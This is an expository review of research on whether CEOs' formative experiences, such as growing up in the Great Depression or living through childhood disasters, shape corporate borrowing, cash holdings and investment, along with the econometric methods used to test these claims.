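# Executives' formative life experiences and corporate risk-taking

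## The question and how corporate risk-taking is measured

Companies differ in how much risk they take when they borrow, spend on new plant or acquisitions, and decide how much cash to keep for a bad year. Researchers in finance and management have asked whether some of these differences stem from the personal history of the chief executive officer (CEO). They look for the effects of formative experiences, meaning events or periods, usually in childhood or early adulthood, that may have a lasting effect on a person's beliefs or preferences. The Economist's *How childhood affects the way your boss behaves at work*, an overview of this research, covers CEOs born in places with toxic waste, CEOs whose home counties suffered deadly natural disasters, and CEOs who started their first job in a recession. The same question now arises for AI companies, because some of their leaders spent early years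 in communities that worried about catastrophic risk from AI before that concern was mainstream.

### Similar firms, different debts

A company can pay for its plans with retained profits, borrowed money, or new shares. Economists have two main theories of how it chooses. In trade-off theory, a firm borrows because interest is tax-deductible, and it stops when one more dollar of debt would add as much to the expected cost of financial distress as it saves in tax. In pecking-order theory, managers know more about their firm than investors do, so when a firm sells shares, investors suspect that its managers think the shares are overpriced. The firm therefore uses its own cash first, then debt, and sells shares last.

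The CEO's personal characteristics play little part in either theory. Much of the older research assumes that two firms with similar technology and markets will make similar choices whoever runs them, as Bertrand and Schoar (2003) explain in *Managing with Style*.

Firms in the same industry often finance themselves differently. MacKay and Phillips (2002), in *Is There an Optimal Industry Financial Structure?*, examined firms in 142 competitive American industries between 1981 and 2000. Industry accounted for only 11% of the variation in financing, stable differences between firms for 64%, and changes within firms over time for the remaining 25%.

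Adding more facts about each firm helps only somewhat. In *Back to the Beginning*, Lemmon, Roberts and Zender (2008) studied leverage, the share of a firm's financing that comes from debt, at non-financial companies from 1965 to 2003. The usual predictors, such as size, profitability and industry, explained 18% to 29% of the variation. A model with only a separate constant for each firm explained 60%. They also sorted firms into four groups by leverage and followed each group for 20 years. Average leverage fell from 55% to 35% in the most indebted group and rose from 3% to 19% in the least indebted, so the gap narrowed but did not close. When they sorted firms by the part of leverage that the usual predictors could not explain, the groups still differed by as much as 11 percentage points after 20 years.

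One candidate for the missing factor is the chief executive. Donaldson (1990), in *Voluntary restructuring*, an article about the food company General Mills, suggested that the collapse of the capital markets still influenced corporate leaders who had been young adults in the 1930s. He wrote that they were "deeply skeptical of the public capital markets" and had "an instinctive affinity for a strategy of self-sufficiency". His remark came from a case study with no comparison group. Graham and Narasimhan (2004), in *Corporate Survival and Managerial Experiences During the Great Depression*, tested whether the Depression had a lasting effect on corporate decisions in the 1940s. Malmendier, Tate and Yan (2011), in *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, quote Donaldson's remark and test the idea on large American firms of the 1980s and 1990s. They also test the effect of a second experience,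 military service.

A single CEO's childhood cannot explain the differences between firms that Lemmon and colleagues found, which last for more than twenty years and began before the firms went public. CEOs in Malmendier and colleagues' sample had an average tenure of about nine years. A run of similar CEOs could produce such lasting differences, and Malmendier and colleagues suggest that managers' beliefs may matter most in firms with family owners, long-serving managers or a habit of hiring people with a particular "style". But their cleanest comparisons are between successive CEOs of the same firm. These comparisons draw on the 25% of variation that lies within firms and leave the 64% between firms mostly unexplained.

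### What counts as risk

Leverage is the most common measure. Malmendier and her co-authors calculate book leverage by dividing a firm's debt by its debt plus book equity, the shareholders' stake as accountants record it. For market leverage, they use the stock-market value of that stake instead. A firm with $40 million of debt and $60 million of book equity has book leverage of 40%; if its shares are worth $120 million on the market, its market leverage is 25%. High leverage is risky because the firm owes interest even in bad years, so a slump that a debt-free firm would survive can bankrupt it. Market leverage has a drawback as evidence about CEOs because it also changes with the share price. If the price halves, this firm's market leverage rises from 25% to 40% with no new borrowing.

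A related measure, "kink", is the amount of interest a firm could pay before the expected tax saving on each extra dollar began to shrink, divided by the interest it actually pays. A firm that could pay $30 million before reaching that point, but pays $10 million, has a kink of 3. A kink above 1 suggests that the firm is passing up tax savings it could get by borrowing more, so a high kink means cautious borrowing.

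Researchers treat large cash holdings, usually measured as a share of total assets, as a sign of caution, whereas they treat high leverage as a sign of risk-taking. Cash lets a firm pay its bills when sales fall or lenders cut back.

The financing deficit is the gap between what a firm spends in a year and the cash it generates:

financing deficit = dividends + net investment + increase in working capital − cash flow after interest and taxes

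A firm that pays $10 million in dividends, invests $60 million, leaves its working capital (roughly, the money tied up in day-to-day operations) unchanged and generates $50 million has a deficit of $20 million. A CEO's taste for risk shows in whether they fill the deficit with debt, new shares or reserves, more than in its size, because debt adds payments that the firm cannot skip. A new CEO inherits old debts, so a firm's leverage may reflect a predecessor's choices for years, whereas how to fill this year's deficit is a current decision. For that reason, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) measure how firms finance their deficits in *What doesn’t kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, a study of CEOs and childhood natural disasters. On average, firms in their sample issued 69 cents of new debt for each dollar of deficit, a baseline against which an individual CEO can be judged.

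Capital investment is spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. It counts as risk because the firm commits the money before it knows whether customers will come. Bernile and his co-authors regard acquisitions, the purchase of other companies, as riskier than growth from within because they usually take a great deal of time and money. Paying for an acquisition in cash is riskier than paying in the buyer's own shares, because the buyer then bears the whole loss if the target proves to be worth less than expected, instead of passing part of it to the seller.

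All of these are choices or the direct results of choices. Share-price volatility, the size of the swings in a firm's share price, shows how risky the firm turned out to be for its owners. Bernile and his co-authors calculate it from daily returns over a year. They also isolate the part that market-wide movements do not explain, where a particular CEO's effect is more likely to appear. Even this part is a noisy guide to the CEO's character, since a lawsuit or a failed product also moves the price.

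Low debt and low investment are different kinds of caution, since low debt protects a firm against default and low investment protects it against failed projects. A CEO who borrows nothing can still build ten factories out of retained profits, and a CEO can also borrow heavily without building any. Different kinds of expansion don't always rise together either. Bertrand and Schoar found that managers who made more acquisitions tended to spend less on capital investment and on research and development.

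Low debt does not always mean that a CEO is cautious. Malmendier and her co-authors describe an overconfident CEO who believes that investors undervalue the firm and that outside money therefore costs too much. Such a CEO may borrow little and hoard cash, then spend it on bad projects. They expect a CEO shaped by the Depression to avoid outside money too, but not to spend cash this way. A researcher who looked only at leverage could confuse the two types.

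### One invented firm, two CEOs

Suppose a firm called Calder Pumps has had two CEOs. Doyle, who lived through a deadly flood as a child, ran it for eight years with leverage of 20%. Pratt, who had a quiet childhood, then ran it for eight years with leverage of 30%. Did the flood make Doyle cautious?

Comparing Calder with a rival whose leverage is 45% would not help, because the rival may own land that lenders accept as security, or differ in a dozen other ways. Firm fixed effects deal with this by comparing a firm only with itself over time. In its simplest form the calculation is:

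leverage = firm constant + year constant + *b* × experience + other controls + error

The firm constant accounts for everything about Calder that stays the same, and the year constant accounts for changes common to all firms. "Experience" equals 1 in Doyle's years and 0 in Pratt's. For Calder alone, in a period with no such common changes, *b* would be minus 10 percentage points. Researchers estimate *b* across hundreds of firms. A firm with only one CEO in the data, or with two CEOs who share the same history, adds nothing to the estimate, so the result may depend on far fewer firms than the full sample contains. And if Calder's board decided to expand and hired Pratt to do it, the firm constant does not account for that decision, because the board's plans changed at the same time as the CEO.

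Manager fixed effects instead compare the same manager across firms. If Pratt later moves to another firm and leverage rises there too, that suggests a personal style. Bertrand and Schoar found about 500 managers who had worked in at least two firms, which they needed to separate the manager's effect from the firm's.

Difference-in-differences compares two changes. While Calder's leverage rose by 10 points, a similar firm that kept the same CEO might have gone from 40% to 46% because interest rates fell. Subtracting that 6-point rise leaves 4 points to attribute to the change from Doyle to Pratt. This estimate is only reliable if the two firms' leverage would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Bernile and his co-authors use this approach on a small set of real successions whose timing came from outside events, and find that policy shifted in line with the difference between the old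 and new CEOs' childhoods. They concede that boards seeking a quick change in risk could have picked the new CEOs for that purpose. In another version, they compare CEOs whose childhood county suffered a major fatal disaster with CEOs who were children at the time in unaffected counties within 100 miles.

An instrument is useful when people choose their experiences. Suppose that Pratt, unlike Doyle, had volunteered for the army. He may have liked risk all along, and serving may not have changed him. The military draft can act as an instrument because it makes people serve whether or not they want to. Researchers can compare CEOs by their exposure to the draft, regardless of who volunteered. Say that 60% of CEOs from heavily drafted birth years served, against 20% from other years, and that the heavily drafted group runs firms with leverage 2 points higher on average. The difference in service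 is 40 percentage points, so the estimated effect of service on those whom the draft brought in is 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points. The method fails if draft exposure could be linked to leverage in another way, for instance because the heavily drafted group also grew up in a depression. Malmendier and her co-authors rely on the draft more loosely, giving special weight to their results on Second World War veterans because so many of those men had no choice about serving.

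In a placebo test, researchers rerun the analysis on deliberately altered data, where no real effect can exist, to see whether one still appears. Bernile and his co-authors gave each CEO a random birth county, and the apparent effect of disasters disappeared. This suggests the original result was not due to chance, but it does not rule out selective hiring, since randomizing the counties also breaks any link between a CEO's real childhood and the kind of firm that hired them. Bertrand and Schoar instead pretended that each manager had joined the second firm three years early, and they found almost no sign of the manager's style in those years. At Calder, that would mean leverage had not begun to climb before Pratt arrived. The board could still have decided to take on more debt and waited for its new CEO to carry out the plan.

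### Five links from childhood to company policy

A childhood flood can change a firm's debt only if five conditions hold. A person must actually have experienced the flood, it must have left a lasting trait, the person must have become CEO, the CEO must have had power over the firm's debt, and the trait must have led the CEO to change it.

Researchers often have to infer even the childhood experience. Bernile and his co-authors infer it from the disasters that struck a CEO's county of birth when the CEO was between 5 and 15, so they would misclassify a CEO whose family moved away when the child was three. Researchers observe the trait still less often. They usually infer a change in the person from a connection between the childhood and the firm's accounts decades later. Malmendier and her co-authors also counted how often business newspapers described each CEO in words such as "cautious"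 or "frugal", which provides some evidence about the person as well as the firm.

Selection can occur when CEOs are appointed. Bernile and his co-authors found that 66.8% of their CEOs came from counties with a fatal disaster in the relevant ten years of childhood, compared with 67.9% of the American population over a typical ten-year period. So disasters do not seem to make people much more or less likely to become CEOs. They may still affect which firm a CEO runs, because a cautious board may prefer a cautious candidate, and a cautious candidate may prefer a firm with little debt. This process, in which firms and executives choose partners that already suit them, is called matching, and it can produce the same correlation as a CEO who changes the firm.

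Executives' power over policy varies from firm to firm. If a board overrules a CEO who is strongly averse to debt, the firm's accounts will not show that aversion. The chief financial officer (CFO) usually designs a firm's financing. Malmendier and her co-authors had no data on CFOs' personal histories, and they accept that their results could reflect CEOs who work alongside like-minded CFOs. They think it more likely that the CEO has the final say, since the CEO can approve or withdraw a share offering at the last moment. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, which follows top managers from firm to firm, finds that managers have a stronger personal effect on how closely a firm's risk follows the wider market where they have more influence, as in smaller firms.

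## How an early experience could shape later decisions

Researchers disagree about how a childhood flood could still affect the debt of an executive's firm forty years later. In one account, people carry a running average of their experiences, and a bad year in childhood counts for less as time passes. In another, events during a short period of youth have a permanent effect. Others argue that hardship changes people's willingness to take risks, or their confidence that they can cope with danger. The accounts differ most over how much of the effect should remain by the time someone runs a company.

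### A running average of lived experience

Malmendier and Nagel, in *Depression Babies* (2011), studied American households rather than CEOs to test whether people who lived through the 1930s avoided shares for the rest of their lives, as is popularly believed. In standard economic models, each person has a fixed taste for risk and learns from all the available history, so someone who has read about the crash of 1929 should be as wary as someone who lived through it.

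The published version of *Depression Babies* uses data from 1960 to 2007 from the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which households report what they own. Malmendier and Nagel measured risk-taking in four ways: how willing people said they were to take financial risks, whether they owned shares, whether they owned bonds, and what part of their easily sold assets they kept in shares. They also calculated each household's "experienced return", a weighted average of the yearly returns, after inflation, on American shares and government bonds since the head of the household was born.

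Older people differ from younger ones in more than the markets they have lived through. Retired people, for example, have no wages to fall back on if their shares collapse. Comparing generations does not solve this problem, because any two of age, birth year and survey date determine the third. Malmendier and Nagel instead used changes over time in the gap in experience between old and young. In the 1960s, older people's experience of the market included the Depression, while younger people's did not. By the early 1980s, the young had known mostly poor markets, while the old had also seen good ones. Share ownership among the old rose relative to the young between the two periods, as would be expected if experience matters. Malmendier and Nagel found the same pattern when they controlled for age, survey year, income and wealth.

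*Experience Effects in Finance* (Malmendier, 2021), a review of this research, reports that people at the 90th percentile of experienced share returns were 10.2 percentage points more likely to own shares than people at the 10th percentile. This is a large difference, given that only 34.2% of the sample owned any. The equivalent gap for bonds was 11.4 points, compared with average ownership of 37.6%.

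In *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference?*, a laboratory experiment published in 2018, people who went through a market crash held on average 6% less of their assets in shares than people who did not. This result also supports the idea that experience causes caution, but the experiment can't show whether the caution would last for decades.

### How fast an early year fades

Malmendier and Nagel did not assume that recent years matter more. They let the data decide, with this formula:

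weight on the year *k* years ago = (age − *k*)^λ ÷ the sum of the same term over all years lived

If λ (lambda) is zero, every year counts equally. If it is above zero, recent years count more, and if it is below zero, early years count more. The estimates showed that recent years count more, although the method could have shown that childhood dominates. The estimate of λ was 1.3 for owning shares and for owning bonds, and 1.4 for stated willingness to take risks. Malmendier uses 1.5 as the average across all the estimations.

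For a 50-year-old with a λ of 1.5, the term for the year she was 10, 40 years ago, is 10^1.5, or about 31.6. The terms for ages 1 to 49 add up to about 6,895, so the year at age 10 gets 31.6 ÷ 6,895, or 0.46% of the weight. Last year's term is 49^1.5, or 343, which gives it 5.0%, nearly eleven times as much.

| Share of a 50-year-old's total weight | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year at age 10 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.46% |
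| Ages 5 to 15 together | 22.4% | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| Last year alone | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |

Bernile and his co-authors look for disasters that occurred when an executive was between 5 and 15 years old. With a λ of 1.5, those years together carry about as much weight as the most recent year alone.

An early event can still matter if it was extreme. American shares lost about 36% in 2008 after inflation, against an average yearly gain of 8.2% since 1871, which is a shortfall of some 44 points. Malmendier and Nagel calculated that 2008 made up 6.7% of the experience of someone aged 30 in 2009, enough to lower that person's experienced return by about 3 points. They estimated that this would cut share ownership in the age group by about 6 points, from roughly 20%. For 60-year-olds the effect would be half as large. But the weight on 2008 drops to 3.8% when the 30-year-old turns 40, and to 1.7%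 at 60, so most of the effect is gone after thirty years. (These weights imply a λ close to 1. A higher λ would make the crash count for more at first and fade faster.)

The same arithmetic makes it harder to attribute a CEO's decisions to growing up in the Depression. Suppose a CEO born in 1920 is deciding in 1980 how much to borrow. With a λ of 1.5, the 1930s make up about 5% of his weighted experience and the 1970s about 37%. For a rival born in 1935, the 1930s count for almost nothing and the 1970s for about 47%. The two men differ more in the weight they give the 1970s than in the weight they give the Depression. If their firms borrow very differently because of the 1930s, either that decade was so bad that a 5% weight was enough, or a running average doesn't fully describe how experience affects CEOs. However, Malmendier and Nagel fitted the formula to households' investments, and a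 CEO's wariness of debt may fade at a different rate.

### Why knowing the facts may not help

The evidence that personal history matters less to chief executives than to households is weak, although executives have advisers, forecasts and a century of market data. Malmendier and Nagel found no significant difference in the strength of the effect between people with and without a college degree, or between those with more and less money in easily sold assets. Malmendier also cites research on the committee that sets American interest rates, whose members shift their inflation forecasts towards the inflation they have lived through, even though they know the historical figures as well as anyone.

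Malmendier (2021), in *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise*, uses brain science to explain this. When one nerve cell repeatedly signals to another, the connection between them strengthens, and later even a weak signal gets through. Emotion adds to this, because the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes strong feelings, affects what other regions store, and people remember arousing events better. Reading a statistic about bank failures has a much weaker effect than seeing one's father come home without his savings. This difference also matters for AI leaders, who were exposed early on to arguments about a catastrophe rather than to a catastrophe itself.

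All this makes lasting effects plausible, but it doesn't show that a particular childhood event changes a particular financial decision. Malmendier calls the step from molecules to human choices "necessarily daring" because no current technology can trace an experience through the brain to an action. In her account, the effects can also fade, because the brain keeps changing throughout life and new experiences weaken the influence of old ones.

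Economists have since paid more attention to how people recall the past, part of what Barberis (2025), in *Behavioral Finance at 40*, calls the field's "cognitive turn". Malmendier describes a model by Jessica Wachter and Michael Kahana in which people recall an event more easily if it is recent, if it resembles the present situation, or if it happened alongside something now on their minds. In this model, an early experience need not fade smoothly. A CEO who saw banks fail as a child might borrow like other CEOs for twenty years, then cut debt much faster than they do when lenders begin to panic. A study that averages over good and bad years could miss this. Koo, Wang and Wu (2026) apply the same idea about memory to bias in managers' earnings forecasts.

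Even the simple running average differs from theories in which investors overreact to the last year or two. Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2020) argue that such theories cannot explain why economic shocks seem to alter investment and spending for decades.

### Imprinting and sensitive periods

Imprinting, the rival idea to gradual fading, is the claim that experiences in a short sensitive period have effects that persist when circumstances change. The term comes from the study of animals such as ducklings, which learn soon after hatching which creature to follow and do not easily unlearn it. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, draws on research on ducks and chickens, songbirds learning to sing, barn owls learning to locate sounds, and the development of vision in mammals. He argues that sensitive periods are a property of particular nerve circuits,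 and that early experience tends to change those circuits more than behaviour shows. There may therefore be many sensitive periods, each for a different ability, but this work does not identify one for attitudes to corporate debt.

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik brought together management research on the idea in 2013. In their definition, a person or organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a sensitive period, and these features "continue to persist despite significant environmental changes in subsequent periods". Researchers differ on when this period occurs. *CEO early-life disaster experience and corporate social performance* (O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and Fan, 2021) places it in childhood and early adolescence. Other researchers place it at the start of a career, when a first mentor or the state of the economy might have a lasting influence.

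The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people form their basic political and economic attitudes in late adolescence and early adulthood, roughly ages 18 to 25, and change them little afterwards. Paola Giuliano and Antonio Spilimbergo found support for it in American surveys, where people who had lived through a recession at those ages were more likely to believe that success depends on luck and to favour redistribution. The sociologist Glen Elder followed two groups of Californian children through the Depression and into adulthood, and found that boys who were still small when their families lost income generally fared worse than those who were already teenagers. The running average predicts the opposite, because it gives the earliest years the least weight.

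Malmendier and Nagel's data allow a partial test. If experiences between the ages of 18 and 25 had a special effect, the weights should peak at those ages instead of rising steadily towards the present. They tried humps, U-shapes and steps, and none fitted the data better than the simple formula. This is evidence against a sensitive period for households' investments. But the survey questioned different households each time, and Malmendier concedes that following the same people for longer might distinguish the possibilities more clearly. She also concedes that weights that decline steadily into the past may miss the greater plasticity of the young brain. She cites an estimate that a nerve cell in the brain's outer layer has about 2,500 connections at birth and perhaps 15,000 at the age of three, and that the number roughly halves by adulthood.

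A single formula for how experience shapes decisions has trouble fitting the evidence from Germany. In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that the economic growth people had experienced over their lives, especially in recent years, predicted whether they owned shares if they had grown up in West Germany, but not if they had grown up in communist East Germany. One explanation is that a communist upbringing had a lasting effect on how people respond to later prosperity. Another is that East Germans learned nothing about shares from growth in an economy without a stock market, so most of their years do not belong in the average of past growth.

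Imprinting theory describes persistence more than it explains it. If a trait lasts, researchers call it an imprint, and if it vanishes, they can conclude that the experience fell outside the sensitive period. *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (Becker, 2025) notes that founders can have a lasting impact on their organisations but that knowledge of how this happens is still limited. *Conditional Endurance* (2026) calls the mechanisms that keep imprints alive "under-specified". Both works concern organisations, where rules and hiring could explain persistence. A founder who distrusts banks may write rules against borrowing and hire like-minded people. The firm could then stay cautious long after the founder had changed their mind or left.

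### When hardship changes the appetite for risk

Besides teaching lessons about the world, an early event could change how a person responds to danger. People who have suffered badly may find the prospect of loss harder to bear, while those who have come through danger unharmed may grow used to it (desensitisation) and later find a risky takeover less frightening than other people do. Bernile and his co-authors combine the two ideas and expect moderate exposure to disaster to make CEOs bolder and severe exposure to make them cautious.

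Early experiences can also make people bolder by giving them confidence. According to Malmendier and colleagues' study of CEOs, Elder and his colleagues argue that soldiers learn skills in combat that convince them they can handle stress and risk later. Such a veteran may dislike danger as much as anyone but feel better able to manage it.

O'Sullivan and colleagues rely on the theory of post-traumatic growth, developed by the psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun. In this theory, a traumatic event forces people to go over what happened and reconsider their goals and values. Some gain better control of their emotions, closer relationships and a stronger sense of responsibility for others. O'Sullivan and colleagues expect this growth to last, and to last longest when the trauma comes early in life. They cite studies that found such growth in child survivors of the Holocaust at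 an average age of 68, in former German child soldiers at an average age of 78, and in survivors of the bombing of Dresden 52 years after it.

These intervals are impressive, but researchers usually measure post-traumatic growth by asking people how they think they have changed. A woman of 68 cannot know how she would have turned out without the war, and people who have suffered have reason to look for some good in their suffering. The studies also exclude anyone who died young or did not want to take part.

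Post-traumatic growth does not clearly predict whether a CEO will borrow more or less either. O'Sullivan and his co-authors use it to predict how firms treat employees, customers and society. Their main prediction is that CEOs with early disaster experience will avoid doing harm. Better control of their emotions might lead CEOs to borrow more, because a bad year would alarm them less, but a sense of responsibility might lead the same CEOs to borrow less, because employees lose their jobs when a firm fails.

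The argument also has a physiological version. The prefrontal cortex helps people cope with stress, and O'Sullivan and his co-authors cite a study that found part of it thicker in trauma survivors than in a comparison group. In another study they cite, the volume of well-connected tissue in the same area increased among students who reported personal growth after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. If hardship changes the brain's response to stress, the effect might well outlast any memory of the event. But those students were young adults who had been through the earthquake recently, so their scans cannot show whether a change that began at age eight would last until fifty-five.

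### Different beliefs or different tastes

A belief, in economics, is the probability that someone attaches to an outcome. A preference, or taste for risk, is how much the person minds or enjoys that outcome. Suppose two CEOs can each borrow to build a factory that will gain $20 million in normal times and lose $40 million in a slump. The first thinks a slump has a 40% chance and minds a lost dollar exactly as much as she values a gained one:

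0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = −4

The second thinks a slump has only a 20% chance but minds each lost dollar two and a half times as much:

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 × 2.5 = −4

Two CEOs may both refuse to borrow, one because she expects a slump and the other because he strongly dislikes losses, and their firms' accounts would look identical. Choices under risk depend on the probability of each outcome multiplied by its value to the person choosing, so an observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether beliefs or tastes explain it. Self-confidence is a belief, although it is easy to mistake for a taste, because a CEO who thinks she could steer her firm through a slump expects to lose less in one.

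The difference affects how long the caution should last. Ten years without a slump ought to make the first CEO more willing to borrow, because her forecast will improve. The second already expects good times, so ten good years give him little reason to change. Showing both CEOs better statistics would be a quicker way to tell a belief from a taste, but it may not work. If Malmendier is right that facts do little to undo the effect of experience, a belief that came from experience could be as hard to change as a taste.

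Researchers can ask households directly what returns they expect. Using surveys of investors from 1998 to 2007, Malmendier and Nagel found that when people's experienced share returns were one percentage point higher, the returns they expected over the next year were 0.5 to 0.6 points higher. These answers could still reflect attitudes to risk rather than beliefs, if people who dislike risk give gloomier forecasts. Adam, Matveev and Nagel tested two forms of this objection in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?* If people fully discounted their forecasts for risk, they would expect shares to earn no more than a safe asset, yet their forecasts are reliably much higher than safe interest rates. If people instead leaned towards the worst case, they would always be pessimistic, and they are not. Experience therefore seems to change beliefs, though it may also change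 attitudes to risk, which Malmendier does not rule out.

Studies of firms seldom record what the CEO expected when the firm borrowed. Malmendier and colleagues accept that experience may work by "changing beliefs or changing preferences" and do not try to separate the two. Their measure of overconfidence has the same ambiguity. They treat keeping valuable stock options that could be cashed in as a sign that a CEO expects too much of the firm. They have to argue against the alternative explanation that a CEO might keep the options because he or she did not mind the risk.

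Malmendier and Nagel found that the share returns people had experienced did not predict whether they owned bonds, and the bond returns they had experienced did not predict whether they owned shares. If experience had made people more averse to risk in general, it should have affected their ownership of both. This indirect evidence suggests that people had instead learned something specific to shares or to bonds. Economists call this pattern domain specificity.

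Some claims about how early experiences affect CEOs are easier to believe than others. A child of the Depression could learn to distrust banks and stock markets, and a CEO who distrusts them will avoid outside money even if their taste for risk hasn't changed. But a flood provides no evidence about interest rates or share prices. If childhood floods affect corporate debt, they probably do so by changing something broader, such as the CEO's fear of loss or confidence in a crisis. That inference depends on where one domain of experience ends and the next begins, which Malmendier describes as an open question. For example, a child whose parents had to borrow to rebuild a flooded house may have learned a lot about debt.

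## Growing up in economic hardship and reluctance to borrow

Anyone who ran an American company in the 1930s had good reason to fear debt. Graham and Narasimhan collected the accounts of 446 industrial firms on the New York Stock Exchange and found that those with more debt in 1928 were much more likely to fail over the next ten years. By 1938, 103 of the firms had gone bankrupt, been liquidated or been forced to reorganise. Among firms whose shares were cheap relative to book value in 1928, the market value of a dollar of assets had risen by 55% in the least indebted quarter and by 13% in the most indebted.

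A manager who borrowed little in 1945 may therefore have drawn a sensible conclusion from facts available to everyone. To show that personal history matters, researchers need to find that people who experienced the Depression borrowed less than people who only knew about it.

### Company presidents in the 1940s

Graham and Narasimhan measured debt as a share of total assets. The average fell from 11.7% in 1928 to 8.1% in 1938, and had risen to only 9.7% by 1948, when the economy had recovered. Over the same years, the median fell from 6.9% to 1.0%, then rose to 4.2%. Lenders as well as managers may have been wary, so these figures are weak evidence of either group's attitudes. Graham and Narasimhan then examined which firms changed their debt most between 1938 and 1948.

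Firms with high debt in 1928 cut it in the 1940s by roughly 6 to 15 percentage points relative to other firms. But the cut was about as large at fast-growing firms, where high debt had done little extra harm during the Depression, so its size doesn't match how much each firm had suffered. Heavily indebted firms also tend to move back towards average debt levels in ordinary times, as Lemmon and colleagues found for a later period.

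The evidence about individuals comes from 190 firms whose president left between 1938 and 1948. Debt rose by about 3 percentage points more at these firms than at firms that kept their president, a large difference when the average was 8%. A change of board chairman had no such effect. Graham and Narasimhan conclude that the departing president's experience seems to have stopped influencing the firm once he left.

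This is harder to accept because they found that debt rose by a similar amount whether the new president came from outside or had been an officer of the same firm during the Depression. Officers who had watched the firm struggle through the 1930s were apparently willing to borrow once in charge. Perhaps only the person who carried the responsibility became afraid of debt. Or perhaps new presidents borrow more whatever their predecessors lived through, because boards often change leaders when they want to expand. The rise was also clearest at firms with cheap shares and little debt, which had come through the Depression comparatively well, rather than at firms where the old president had seen debt do damage.

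Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward, is an extreme case. He hoarded cash after the Second World War because he expected another depression, while his rival Sears built stores in the new suburbs. But Avery was already in his fifties when the Depression began, and the other company presidents in Graham and Narasimhan's study were also adults. Their study is about how running a company through a disaster affects someone, and it offers little evidence about childhood.

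### CEOs born in the 1920s

Malmendier and colleagues studied CEOs who had been children during the Depression. Their initial sample covered 1980 to 1994 and included 477 American firms that had each appeared at least four times on a Forbes list of the country's largest companies. They dropped financial firms, regulated utilities and firms without the necessary accounting data, which left 190 firms and 343 CEOs for the Depression analysis. Of these CEOs, 132 were "Depression babies", born between 1920 and 1929.

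These birth years fit the theory only loosely. Malmendier and her co-authors hypothesize about CEOs who lived through the Depression "in early adulthood", but someone born in 1929 was a baby at the crash and ten years old in 1939. The young adults of the 1930s whom Donaldson described were born around 1910. Any who still ran a company in the 1980s are in the comparison group, and so is a CEO born in 1930, who spent his whole early childhood in the Depression. If the Depression affected them too, the study understates its effect.

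The main test uses kink, which is higher when a firm borrows more cautiously. Kink averaged 3.9 across firms, and without controls it was 0.90 higher at firms with Depression CEOs than at other firms. The gap fell to 0.505 when Malmendier and her co-authors controlled for the CEO's age and tenure, the industry, and many firm characteristics, such as size and profitability. Part of the original gap probably arose because Depression CEOs tended to run more profitable firms, which have more unused room to borrow whoever is in charge.

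A gap of 0.505 is 13% of the average kink. Suppose a firm with the average kink pays $10 million in interest and could pay $39.3 million before its tax savings began to shrink. Raising its kink by 0.505 would mean paying about $8.9 million instead. At the same interest rate, the Depression CEO would carry about 11% less debt, which is noticeable but does not amount to refusing to borrow. The estimate is also uncertain. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

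Overconfident CEOs can also leave tax savings unused, and in this sample they were more likely than other CEOs to be Depression babies, so Malmendier and her co-authors put both traits into the same regression. The Depression estimate barely changed, at 0.484, but the chance of seeing a gap that large if there were no real effect rose to about 9%.

Malmendier and her co-authors find no significant relation between Depression birth and market leverage when comparing CEOs of the same firm. They had not predicted one, and a CEO who avoids both borrowing and issuing shares could end up with an ordinary ratio of debt to equity. But without support from leverage, the evidence that these CEOs are reluctant to borrow rests on one measure.

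A CEO could also leave debt unused because he prefers to sell shares. To check this, Malmendier and her co-authors sorted the years under Depression CEOs by kink and calculated net share issues (shares sold minus shares bought back). They did the same for the CEOs they classed as overconfident.

| Kink | Depression CEOs: net share issues, % of assets | Overconfident CEOs: net share issues, % of assets |
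|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | +0.95 | +2.87 |
| 1 to 3 | +0.28 | +0.60 |
| 3 to 7 | −0.09 | +0.50 |
| Above 7 | −1.05 | +0.35 |

The Depression CEOs who borrowed most cautiously bought back more shares than they sold, so they were not replacing debt with equity. They seem to have relied on the firm's own cash, as Donaldson's remark about self-sufficiency would suggest. But across the whole sample, firms with high kinks were less likely to issue shares, whoever ran them. A profitable firm with plenty of cash doesn't need to borrow or issue shares. The table therefore doesn't show that avoiding both is specific to CEOs who grew up in the Depression.

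These CEOs made acquisitions about as often as other CEOs, so they did not avoid every kind of risk. This is what one would expect if they had learned to distrust outside financing in particular, much as the households Malmendier and Nagel studied seemed to learn about shares and bonds separately.

The count of press descriptions adds little evidence. Newspapers used words such as "cautious" and "frugal" slightly more often for Depression CEOs (a correlation of 0.04), but the correlation was no longer statistically significant once Malmendier and her co-authors controlled for the CEO's age and total press coverage.

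They also could not repeat the test on newer data. They assembled a second sample of about 1,500 firms from 1992 to 2007, but most of the Depression generation had retired by then, and its members ran the firm in only 3% of the observations. The finding for American CEOs therefore depends on one group of large companies over fifteen years.

### Birth year, age and calendar year

Everyone born in the same year in the same country lived through the Depression at the same age. When researchers define exposure by birth year, everyone in that generation counts as exposed, so they have to compare it with other generations, which also differ in other ways.

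Age is the most obvious difference, and no comparison of CEOs born in different years can hold both age and calendar year constant. A CEO born in 1925 was 55 in 1980 and 69 in 1994, while one born in 1935 was 45 and then 59. If a researcher compares them at the same age instead, the first is running his company ten years earlier, with different interest rates, tax laws and fashions in finance.

To address this problem, Malmendier and Nagel had almost fifty years of household surveys and a measure of experience that changed from year to year. The CEO study covers fifteen years and divides CEOs into only two groups. Malmendier and her co-authors assume that kink changes smoothly with a CEO's age, first along a straight line and then, as a check, along a curve. They attribute any remaining difference for those born in the 1920s to the Depression. If CEOs turn cautious abruptly as retirement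 approaches, some of that caution would look like an effect of the Depression. Age certainly matters for share issues. When firms raised money from public markets, the tendency to issue fewer shares was about twice as strongly correlated with the CEO's age as with a birth date in the 1920s.

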